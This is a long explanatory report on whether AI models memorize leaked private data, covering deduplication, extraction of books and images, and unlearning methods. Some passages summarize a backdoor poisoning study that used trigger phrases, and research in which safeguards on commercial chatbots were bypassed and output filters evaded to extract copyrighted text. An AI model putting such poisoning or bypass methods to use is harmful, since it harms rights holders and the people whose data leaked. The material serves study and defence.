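To remove duplicate pictures, developers can use perceptual hashes or embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an item, and items with similar content get similar lists. A method called SemDeDup sorts items into groups and, within each group, drops those whose embeddings are too close to another item's. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when the lists a and b point in the same direction. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) applies SemDeDup to text, and the method works the same way with a network that reads pictures. It may catch a cropped or recolored drawing that a perceptual hash misses, but it may also treat two different drawings of the same character as duplicates.

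*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) recommended removing duplicates from training data. According to the summary of that work in *Merlin* (2026), this reduced word-for-word memorization about tenfold. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) compared a million samples from each of two models with 1.5 billion parameters. The model trained on deduplicated data produced about 20 times less text copied from its training data than the other model.

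None of these steps compares the corpus with a list of stolen files, so a stolen file that appears only once goes unnoticed. The software is built to keep documents such as a private message that exists nowhere else.

### Copies that get past the filter

Small edits can stop MinHash from detecting a copy. A 100-word message contains 96 five-word shingles, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them. Changing three words that are far enough apart leaves the two versions with 81 shingles in common out of 111 distinct ones. Their similarity is then 0.73, which is below the usual threshold. Surrounding text has a larger effect. If two web pages each quote the unchanged message alongside 300 words of their own, their similarity is only about 0.14.

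Copies often survive deduplication in practice. After deduplication for Wieszcz-XIX, about 6 percent of a sample of documents were still at least half contained in the rest of the corpus. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes how small updates to a page between crawler visits pushed the copies below the similarity threshold. *ManufactuBERT* notes that FineWeb, a widely used web corpus, removes duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that stays online can return with every new crawl.

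These near-copies still add to memorization. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment that planted ten versions of a sequence, then tested whether the model had trained on it. The test's AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, was 0.90 with identical copies and 0.87 with four tokens replaced in each copy. According to *Merlin*, a near-copy in that work contributed about 0.8 times as much as an exact one.

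Near-copies also misled Wei and colleagues in the Hubble study. One of their test sets contained groups of questions that opened with the same sentence, and the random draw gave questions in the same group different numbers of copies, including zero. The models trained on planted items then got more than half of the never-planted questions right, while the standard models got almost none, so the team stopped using that set to measure the effect of corpus size.

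Some developers remove duplicate documents but still give extra weight in training to those that were widely copied. *FineWeb2* (2025) recorded how many documents each cluster of duplicates had contained and used the number to decide how often to train on the one it kept. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) offers similar weights for its Portuguese corpus, with a cap for very large clusters, which are often spam. Developers do this because pages that many sites copy tend to be worth reading, but a leak that many sites copy would get the same extra weight.

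### Planting as an attack

Researchers have also asked whether outsiders could plant data in training corpora. In 2023, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* examined ten popular datasets and concluded that this was possible. It reported no known real attack on such a dataset at the time. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that outsiders could get text into about 0.13 percent of Common Crawl's documents through ordinary public comments. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, an open corpus drawn mostly from Common Crawl. But only about 7 percent of the ordinary comments that the crawl had captured got through filtering, so posting a stolen message in a comment would be far from guaranteeing that a model trains on it.

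To test how much planted text an attacker would need, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in which a trigger phrase preceded random nonsense, to teach the models to write nonsense whenever the phrase appeared. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

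The 250 documents all taught the same simple habit, so the result is not evidence that a model would memorize 250 stolen files. Each document contained different nonsense, which the model did not have to repeat. In an archive of 20,000 private files, each file has its own content, and memorizing one gives a model little help with the next. The trigger phrase was probably also easier to learn than ordinary private text, because nothing else in the corpus taught the model what should follow it.

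The result still seems at odds with Hubble, where a larger corpus weakened memorization. Part of the explanation may be that Souly and colleagues mostly enlarged the model along with the corpus, and larger models learn from fewer examples. This can't fully explain the difference, because they also trained their two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. Adding other text may weaken a general habit less than it weakens memory of specific content. The two studies' findings on timing are closer. In a related experiment that taught models to switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the habit. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such habits persist after the tuning that turns a raw model into a finished assistant.

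### One posting, 16 mirrors and 64 versions

Suppose one of the stolen messages contains a client's name and home address, and a model about the size of the larger Hubble models trains on it.

If the message appears on only one website, deduplication doesn't remove it. The model then trains on it once and, based on the evidence above, is unlikely to repeat it word for word. Some trace may remain, but it would be hard to distinguish from chance with the usual tests.

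If 16 websites mirror the same page, the risk depends on the size of the training corpus and how the developer deduplicates it. Without deduplication, 16 copies in a corpus of 100 billion tokens could be enough for someone who already has most of the message to extract the address from the model. The risk would be lower in a corpus of 500 billion tokens. Thorough deduplication leaves one copy, as if the page had been posted only once. If the developer deduplicates each crawl separately and the mirrors stay up through six crawls, six copies remain. Weighting pages by the size of their duplicate cluster could then restore some of the repeats.

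Sixty-four varied copies are the worst of these cases, because MinHash may leave most of them in the training set. If reposters changed only a few words in each copy, and the 0.8 figure applies here too, the 64 copies are equivalent to about 51 exact ones. If people retold the message in their own words, the model is less likely to reproduce the original text, but the results with paraphrased biographies suggest that someone who knows only the client's name might be able to get the address from the model.

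The drawings are harder to assess because all these planting experiments used language models, and image models learn in a different way. More copies of a drawing probably also lead to more memorization, but the figures for text can't be assumed to apply to images.

### How far the results reach

Wei and colleagues acknowledge a significant gap between their models and commercial ones such as Meta's Llama 3, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble corpus. If memorization depended only on relative frequency, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 copies in 15 trillion, and few leaked messages would be copied that often. But larger models memorize text from fewer copies. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, an eightfold increase in model size raised the number of excerpts recalled at great length from one to 248. Nobody has measured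 how the effects of more training data and larger model size balance in the largest models.

The nearest attempt is Apertus, which has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its developers planted book excerpts up to 128 times, and on average both versions recalled them no better than excerpts they had never seen. However, the developers used a training method designed to prevent memorization, which skips about 2 percent of the tokens when adjusting the weights, so that the model never learns a passage without gaps. It's hard to tell how much this method contributed, because even 128 copies in 15 trillion tokens is slightly less than one per 100 billion, and Hubble suggests there would be very little recall at that frequency anyway.

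The method could also fail on text that appeared in many copies. Of 10,672 planted excerpts, Apertus closely reproduced 22, all from famous texts such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, which also appeared many times elsewhere in the corpus. Line breaks and spacing differed between the copies, so the method skipped different tokens in each, and the model could learn the tokens skipped in one copy from another. It could memorize a much-reposted leaked message in the same way.

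Larger models probably also retain more from data when copies are more numerous or appear later in training, and rewording the data probably doesn't reliably protect the facts in it. The thresholds, such as 16 copies for a biography, are specific to the models and corpora in which researchers measured them.

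## Attempts to extract training data from released models

Planting experiments work only on models that researchers train themselves. To learn what someone else's model has memorized, researchers usually try extraction, getting the model to output a training item word for word or nearly so. They have recovered nearly complete novels this way, even from commercial chatbots, but little or nothing of most other books they tried.

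### How researchers measure extraction

In the standard test, a researcher splits 100 tokens of training text in half, gives the model the first half (the prefix), and checks whether it continues with the second half (the suffix). Fifty tokens are about 37 words, long enough that a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Shorter matches are much weaker evidence of memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on Wikipedia passages from its training corpus and on similar passages from after its training cutoff. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54 percent of the training passages and about 1.84 percent of the later ones. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was therefore text the model could predict without having memorized it. With 50-token suffixes, the two rates were 0.74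 and 0.04 percent.

In the simplest version of the test, the model picks the likeliest token at each step and only an exact match counts. This misses text that the model would write some of the time. Researchers who can see the model's probabilities can instead calculate how likely it is to write the suffix:

P(suffix | prefix) = P(token 1 | prefix) × P(token 2 | prefix, token 1) × … × P(token 50 | prefix, tokens 1 to 49)

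Even if a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90 percent, its chance of producing the whole passage is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. A chance of 0.1 percent, which several studies use as their minimum for counting a passage as extracted, still requires an average of about 87 percent per token.

Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counts a suffix as near-verbatim if it differs from the original by at most five token insertions, deletions or replacements. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, the simplest test extracted 0.61 percent of passages. Using probabilities raised this to 1.42 percent, and allowing near-verbatim matches raised it to at least 2.57 percent. The gap between the simplest test and the most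 thorough one grew with model size. Some of the differences were as small as a space after a dash, and a copy with a change that small could still expose a client's home address.

Even the best of these rates is a lower bound on memorization. In the *First Principles* study, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had trained on, with a later book by the same author. The model gave passages covering 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than anything comparable in the later book, which is evidence that it had memorized them. But it would almost never output most of them. The chance of getting a passage of probability p at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the least likely of these passages, with p near 10⁻²¹, a tester would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95 percent chance of success. With 100,000 attempts per passage,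 the tester could expect to recover only 12.3 percent of the book verbatim.

### Books from open-weight models

The most detailed evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 of these models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and, at each position, calculated the probability that a model given the first part of the window would produce the rest.

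Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta, no model had memorized as much as 0.4 percent of the text. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *1984* and of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers got it to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book, starting from just "Mr. and Mrs. D".

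For the same model, the average extraction rate across random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6 percent. A company could quote that figure accurately, but an individual author could learn almost nothing from it about their own book.

The results also depended on how much of the original text the researchers supplied. They could extract about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prefixes.

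As a control, the team tested Phi 4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. From one of the books, it reproduced only famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a Barack Obama speech. These quotations appear widely on the web, so a model can reproduce a passage from a book without having trained on the book.

### Books from commercial chatbots

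Users of a commercial model normally can't see its weights, and the company adds safeguards against copying. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short passage from the start of a book and had it continue, which required first bypassing safeguards on two of the four.

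They scored the output by near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in the right order within long, nearly exact passages. A passage needed at least 100 matching words to count. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Safeguards bypassed | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
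| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984*. Most of the other experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10 percent or less of the text. A novel published after all four models had finished training yielded nothing, as expected.

The figure for GPT-4.1 is low mainly because the system refused to continue after the first chapter. Even so, 4.0 percent of the book is about 3,200 words, and the researchers extracted more text when they restarted at each chapter. They warn against using the results to rank the models, because they used different settings for each one and mostly report only the best run.

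In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, after further training on other books, reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of a book by their count. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this count is invalid because it includes matches of only five words, and because the prompts summarized the passages, so a model could have assembled some matching phrases from the summary. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues also did not run the whole procedure on books published after training, which would have shown how many matches arise without memorization.

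Cooper is right about the headline figure. In the revised paper, Liu and colleagues report that 76.6 percent of the matched words in the tests on unrelated authors were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 percent were in runs of 50 or more. But the longest run exceeded 460 words, which neither chance nor a summary can explain, and long runs from GPT-4o covered 68.9 percent of the children's novel *Coraline*. The models had clearly memorized parts of some books, though probably much less of most books than the headline figure suggests.

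Cooper also co-wrote the other four text studies described here, so this evidence comes largely from one circle of researchers. It also covers only commercial models from 2025 or earlier. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no comparable public test of the newest ones.

### Copies of individual pictures

LunaLock threatened to submit artwork, but the evidence on images is older and thinner. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) describes the best-known test, from when Stable Diffusion was new. The researchers took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training data and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in all. They then looked for captions that repeatedly produced nearly the same image. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) reports that this attack recovered 94 training images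 by a strict measure and 109 by eye.

That is about one in 3,200, among images chosen because they were heavily duplicated. A drawing that appears once in the corpus is probably at much lower risk. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a clear correlation between how often an image was duplicated and how often extraction succeeded. Captions matter too, as earlier work summarized by Sharma and Martiniani found that copying was common in models that take text prompts and much rarer in models that don't.

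Deduplication did not fully solve the problem. Later in 2023, Webster's *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* extracted images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4. Some were what Webster calls template copies, in which most of the picture matches a training image and the rest varies. Newer systems produced these even when their developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

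Sharma and Martiniani have since recovered memorized images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without captions or access to the training data. They add noise to a picture, have the model remove the noise, and repeat this thousands of times. Most pictures keep changing, but the process can settle on a memorized image and stay on it for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

Two of the recovered images were rooms from online shops that sell wall art. The shops had pasted many artworks into the same photograph, so the room appeared in the training data far more often than any one artwork. During the test, the room stayed the same while the art on the wall changed. The model had memorized the room, but the test gave no evidence that it had memorized any particular artwork.

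This method can reveal memorized pictures that nobody thought to look for. But in its basic form, the tester can't choose which pictures turn up, so failing to find a particular stolen drawing is weak evidence that the model didn't memorize it. A version that uses prompts can check for a picture the tester suspects was memorized.

Small personalized models may pose a greater risk to the artists than a large lab's model. These are image models that someone has tuned further on a few pictures, for example of one person or by one artist. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes how to recover training pictures from such models after their makers share them online. Anyone with the leaked files could make such a model from a single artist's drawings. Tuning typically goes through a small set of pictures many times, so each drawing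 could have far more influence than it would in a corpus of two billion pictures.

### Copying a picture and imitating a style

Many artists worry less about a model copying one of their drawings than about it drawing the way they do. A model can learn an artist's style from hundreds of pictures without being able to reproduce any of them. It can also memorize a single much-reposted picture without learning the style of the artist who made it.

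*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimates how many training images a model needs before it can recognizably imitate a face or an art style. For three image models, the estimates ranged from 200 to 600, depending on the model and on whether it was imitating faces or styles. The researchers used existing models rather than training new ones on different numbers of images, so other differences between artists, such as how distinctive their work is, could have affected the estimates.

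Suppose one artist in the hypothetical case has 150 finished drawings in a public portfolio and the leak adds 300 private ones. If a lab trains on both, the total passes the lower end of the range, so the leak could make imitation possible even if nobody can extract any of the private drawings. An artist with 1,000 drawings already online was probably past the threshold before the theft, so removing the stolen files may not noticeably change how well the model imitates that artist's style.

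### What output filters do

For text, an output filter can compare the model's answer with a store of protected works and withhold it if too much matches. Liu and colleagues saw this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often returned an empty response with a notice giving the book's title and the position of the matching text. Ahmed and colleagues also encountered this filter but still recovered about three quarters of the Harry Potter book from Gemini.

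A filter of this kind needs something to compare the output with. Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of the books for this purpose. To block the stolen messages, a lab would have to keep them, or at least hashes of short runs of words from them, for as long as the model is in use. A victim who wants the lab to delete every copy may object to this. Filters that look only for exact matches would also miss near-verbatim copies and an address that the model gives in a sentence of its own.

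A filter doesn't change the weights, so the stolen data is still in the model. A German court held in GEMA v. OpenAI that memorization in the weights can itself infringe copyright, and regulators may not accept a filter as deletion.

Companies also tune their models to refuse requests for protected text. This tuning changes the weights, but the text can remain in them. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B both with and without the tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant, and Liu and colleagues tested both versions on the same books. Their coverage score was as high as 92 percent for the raw model and between 10.5 and 24.5 percent for the assistant. When they trained the assistant further on novels by a different author, its score rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent. The score has the flaws that Cooper describes, so the exact figures are doubtful, and better imitation of literary prose may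 explain part of the rise. But the further training did not include the tested books, so the assistant had probably not lost them completely.

### From famous books to private files

Nearly all of the long texts that researchers have extracted are famous. Liu and colleagues found that books with more Goodreads ratings tended to have higher coverage scores (rank correlation 0.70). Popular books are quoted and copied all over the web, and the planting experiments showed that repetition greatly increases memorization. A stolen message posted once on one website is more like *Sandman Slim* than Harry Potter, and is probably even less likely to be extracted. The result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows that a commercial model can retain nearly all of a long text, but it can't be used to estimate how much of a private archive a model would retain.

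Extracting stolen data from a model doesn't always show that the data came from the thieves. A long private message is much stronger evidence of a leak than a finished commission, as is also true of matches in the corpus.

A failed attempt to extract a text is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized it. Companies tune chatbots to answer a text rather than continue it, so an artist who pastes in the first half of a stolen message could get a reply about something else even if the model has memorized the second half.

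The lab could run a better test, because it can see the model's probabilities. It would need comparable messages that the model can't have trained on, such as ones the same artist wrote after the training cutoff. It would then calculate a score for every message, namely the probability that the model continues the first half with the true second half. Following the method in the *First Principles* study, the lab would compute for each stolen message

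p = (1 + number of later messages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of later messages. If there are 99 of them and none scores as high as the stolen one, p is 0.01. A message that the model had never seen would do this well at most 1 percent of the time, provided that the two sets of messages really are alike. If the lab tests 10,000 stolen messages this way, it should expect up to about 100 such results even if the model trained on none of them, so it would need many more later messages to set a stricter limit. And a stolen message with an unremarkable score may still have left a trace in the weights, so the lab can't use this test to show that its model is clean.

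## Unlearning methods and their benchmark results

If the lab finds the stolen messages in its corpus and accepts that a released model was trained on them, it could retrain the model without them, but this usually costs too much to repeat for every removal request. Most unlearning research therefore looks for a cheaper way to adjust the existing weights.

### The ideal model and the forget set

As before, D is the corpus and F is the forget set. R is the retain set. A training procedure A turns a corpus into weights, so the original model has weights θ₀ = A(D) and the ideal model has weights A(R). An unlearning procedure takes θ₀, F and usually a sample of R, and produces new weights θ. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to August 2026, points out that matching the ideal model on a finite list of prompts is not enough for exact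 unlearning.

Most approximate methods look for weights that make a sum like this one small:

J(θ) = λ₁ × forget loss on F + λ₂ × error on R + λ₃ × distance from θ₀

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the stolen items, though the definition of "worse" varies by method. The second term preserves performance on everything else, the third keeps the weights from moving too far, and the λs weight the terms. Some methods leave out the second or third term. The retrained model, A(R), does not appear in the formula, so a method can reach a very low J and still produce a model quite unlike it. To check for this, researchers have to train A(R) as well, which is practical only in small experiments.

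The result also depends on what the lab puts in the forget set F. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on items and altered or paraphrased versions of them, then unlearned only the originals. Most methods left some of the originals' influence in place, and so did even retraining the image models without the originals. The researchers count this as a failure of unlearning. For retraining, I would blame the forget set, since a model trained on fifteen edited reposts of a message has, for practical purposes, trained on the message. The lab therefore has to find the near-copies that deduplication missed before it starts unlearning.

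### Gradient ascent

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training backward on the forget set by moving the weights in the direction that raises the error:

new weights = old weights + η × gradient of the error on the forget items

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work through mid-2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude that gradient ascent takes the model along a new path rather than back through the steps of its original training, and leaves much of what it learned intact underneath.

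A toy model with three weights shows the main problem. Given the start of a stolen sentence, "Please send the fox drawing to Dana at 14 Mill Lane," the model produces the right address with probability σ(a + b). Given the start of a lawful sentence from a museum's website, "Please send the signed form to us at 9 Park Road," it produces the right address with probability σ(a + c). The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. The weight a represents what the two sentences have in common, b affects only the stolen one, and c affects only the lawful one. All three weights start at 1, so both probabilities start at σ(2), or 88.1 percent.

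The error on the stolen sentence is −log p, where p is its probability. The gradient of this error is −(1 − p) for both a and b, and zero for c. With η = 5, one step of gradient ascent lowers a and b by 5 × (1 − 0.881) = 0.596 each, to 0.404. The probability of the stolen address falls to σ(0.808), or 69.2 percent. The probability of the museum's address also falls, to σ(1.404), or 80.3 percent, because it depends on a too.

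The usual remedy is to train normally on a sample of the retain set at the same time. If the sample includes the museum's sentence, normal training raises *a* in the first step by as much as ascent lowers it. The museum's address then rises to 93.1 percent, but the stolen one falls only to 80.3 percent. Protecting lawful text more strongly makes the model forget less per step, and no sample can include every lawful sentence that resembles a stolen message.

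Further steps make things worse because the factor 1 − p grows as the model forgets, so gradient ascent pushes hardest on items the model has already forgotten. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. In their tests, the model briefly came closer to the retrained one, then lost its general abilities and produced gibberish. A model that had never seen the stolen messages would answer a question about them fluently, though probably wrongly, so gibberish is also a sign that the method has failed to produce the behavior of such a model.

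### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues proposed a replacement for the forget loss. Companies often tune chatbots on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. Negative preference optimization, or NPO, treats each forget item as a rejected answer with no preferred one beside it. Its loss is

L = (2/β) × average over F of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p is the probability that the new model gives the item, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The ratio p/p₀ can't be negative, so the logarithm is never less than log 1 = 0, and neither is the loss. Gradient ascent minimizes log p, which has no lower limit, so there is always more to gain by pushing further.

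The difference is easiest to see in the size of the steps. NPO's gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

This factor is 1 at the start, when p = p₀, and shrinks toward zero as the model forgets the item. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. In the toy model with β = 1 and no retain term, the two methods compare as follows:

| Steps | Stolen address, ascent | Museum's address, ascent | Stolen address, NPO | Museum's address, NPO |
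|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 1 | 69.2% | 80.3% | 69.2% | 80.3% |
| 2 | 9.3% | 46.6% | 13.0% | 51.2% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 25.6% |
| 4 | less than 0.001% | 0.006% | 1.1% | 22.4% |

By the fourth step, NPO has almost stopped changing the model, while gradient ascent has wiped out the museum's address. Even with NPO, that address has lost three quarters of its original probability. Zhang and colleagues proved a more general version of this slowdown for a simple classifier whose forget items barely overlap. The classifier's weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. Because NPO only slows the damage, the developer still needs a retain term to limit it.

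### Changing the model's activations

Other methods work on activations, the numbers that a network computes internally on the way from input to output. The best known is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced a set of questions for testing whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge. RMU picks a layer of the network, a random direction u and a scale c, and minimizes

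average over F of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over R of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

where h(x) is the new model's activation on the text x and h₀(x) the original model's. The first term pushes all forget texts toward the same meaningless point, so that the later layers have little to work with. The second keeps the activations on other texts where they were.

An early version of the method, which computed the direction instead of choosing it at random, cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent.

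Those results are for unlearning a whole subject, which is fairly easy to separate from everything else, whereas private messages about drawings look much like other messages about drawings. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested RMU with low and high overlap between the forget text and the retain text. With low overlap, RMU lowered average accuracy on the dangerous questions from 54.7 to 28.4 percent. With high overlap, accuracy fell only to 44.8 percent.

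RMU can also remove too much. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) taught a small model the occupation and university major of 1,024 fictitious people, then tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 of them. RMU lowered accuracy on those occupations to near chance, but accuracy on the majors also fell, from 99 to 19 percent. If the model's internal representations of every text about a person are moved to the same point, they no longer distinguish one fact about that person from another.

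Their own method, PINT, makes a weaker demand. It lets the activations differ from one another but reduces the statistical dependence between each activation and the token that comes next. The measure of dependence, called HSIC, is zero exactly when the two are independent. Shkabrii and colleagues proved that

M − M₀ ≤ C × √HSIC

where M is the share of forget tokens that the model predicts correctly and M₀ is the share it would get right by guessing common words. The factor C depends on the model and can rise as HSIC falls, so a low HSIC does not by itself guarantee forgetting, but in their experiments it never rose enough to cancel the gain. PINT also brought the occupations close to guessing, and it kept the majors at 97 percent.

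### Shaping the output

A fourth family corrects the model's predictions. One of the first such methods, Who's Harry Potter (2023), starts by training a second copy of the model further on the forget set until it knows the text even better. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, give the rule for choosing the next token as

new probability = original − α × (second copy − original)

If the original model gives the house number in a stolen message a probability of 60 percent and the second copy gives it 90 percent, then with α = 1 the new probability is 30 percent. The 30 percentage points taken from the house number go to tokens that the extra training made less likely. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) uses a similar subtraction, with a helper model that learns the forget set and unlearns everything else.

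In this form the method has two drawbacks for stolen data. It leaves the original weights unchanged, as an output filter does. The lab also has to train a second model specifically to memorize the stolen messages and keep it running for as long as the product is in use. UNDIAL, a related method, doesn't need a permanent second model. It lowers the scores of the forget tokens in the original model's predictions and trains the model to match the result, so the correction ends up in the weights.

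### Concept erasure in image models

Most unlearning methods for image generators remove a concept, such as a style, a person or a kind of object. A method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023 is typical. An image model of this kind predicts the noise in a picture, with or without a prompt to guide it, and the difference between the two predictions shows which way the prompt pulls the picture. The method trains the model toward

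new prediction with the prompt = old prediction without it − η × (old prediction with it − old prediction without it)

If the prompt is an artist's name, the model learns to move away from that artist's style whenever the name appears. The developer needs only the name and none of the artist's pictures.

That is convenient, but the request in the hypothetical case is different. For the artist with 150 drawings in a public portfolio and 300 private ones in the leak, erasing the style also suppresses what the model learned from the public drawings, which the lab may have collected lawfully. A model retrained without the leak might still imitate the style from those 150 drawings, so a model that can't imitate it at all is further from the ideal in that respect. The method can also miss the stolen pictures themselves. If the model memorized one captioned "fox in a red coat", erasing the artist's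 name may leave that picture available to anyone who types the caption.

To remove particular pictures, a lab can use gradient ascent to increase the model's error when it restores them. This raises the same problem as the museum's address, but for similar lawful drawings. An artist who mainly fears imitation may still prefer concept erasure, but a lab that uses it shouldn't claim to have removed the stolen files.

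### TOFU and MUSE

Researchers have mostly compared these methods on two benchmarks from 2024. For the first, *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Developers fine-tune a model on all the questions and answers, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else.

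TOFU measures forgetting with a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded correct answer, adjusted for length. A statistical test compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of a model that never saw the forgotten authors. The test's p-value is called the "forget quality," and Zhang and colleagues treat anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A high value means the test found no difference, which is weak evidence if there are few questions. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reports a forget quality of 0.99 out of a possible 1, but for only two forgotten authors, or 40 questions.

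None of the four methods Maini and colleagues tried was effective. When Zhang and colleagues tried to make a model forget 20 authors, only NPO with a retain term passed the test while largely preserving the model's other abilities. To their surprise, as they gave the retain term more weight, forgetting also improved at first. They suspect that the retain term helps the model keep the general form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so that it behaves roughly like a retrained model.

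MUSE is harder and closer to the case of the stolen messages. It uses real text, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and tests whether the unlearned model can still reproduce the text or answer questions about it. It also uses membership inference, a statistical test of whether an item was in the training data. The privacy score is

(AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model

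and should be close to zero. A strongly negative score means that the articles still look like training data. A strongly positive one means that the model now finds them so improbable that this, too, gives them away. Lee and colleagues tested eight methods on 7-billion-parameter models. These are some of the results for news, with the scores for text and questions based on word overlap:

| Model | Reproducing the articles | Questions about the articles | Privacy score | Questions about retained articles |
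|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| Ascent with retain term | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| NPO with retain term | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6% | 28.3 |

In the first two columns, the target is the retrained model's score, which is well above zero because some of the wording and answers can be guessed. Plain gradient ascent scores zero on both and comes nearest to the right privacy score, but only because the model can no longer answer anything. NPO with a retain term almost never reproduces the articles but still answers many questions about them. It therefore does badly on the second column, which is the relevant one for a client whose address is in a stolen message.

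Larger forget sets also did more damage. When Lee and colleagues increased the forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, the models' scores on retained articles fell. Scores also fell when unlearning requests came one after another. Ten thousand stolen messages of 100 words each would total about 1.4 million tokens, which is within this range, and a large lab would have to expect more than one such request.

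As Wei and colleagues point out, the models in both TOFU and MUSE learned the forget data in fine-tuning, after the main training run. A stolen message collected by a web crawl usually enters during the main run, and the model then trains on billions of other tokens. It isn't obvious which case is harder. The crawled message may have left a much fainter trace, or the later training may have tied it to more of what the model knows. A good score on either benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how a method will do on a crawled message.

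### Unlearning data from the main training run

The Hubble models allow a more realistic test because they learned the planted items during the main training run. Wei and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens and tested it with passages from little-read books and biographies of fictional people. Half of the items planted 256 times became the forget set. The model was supposed to keep the other half, which were closely similar, and a third group contained similar items it had never seen. Ideally, the model after unlearning would match, on the forget set, the model trained without planted text, and would match the original model on everything else.

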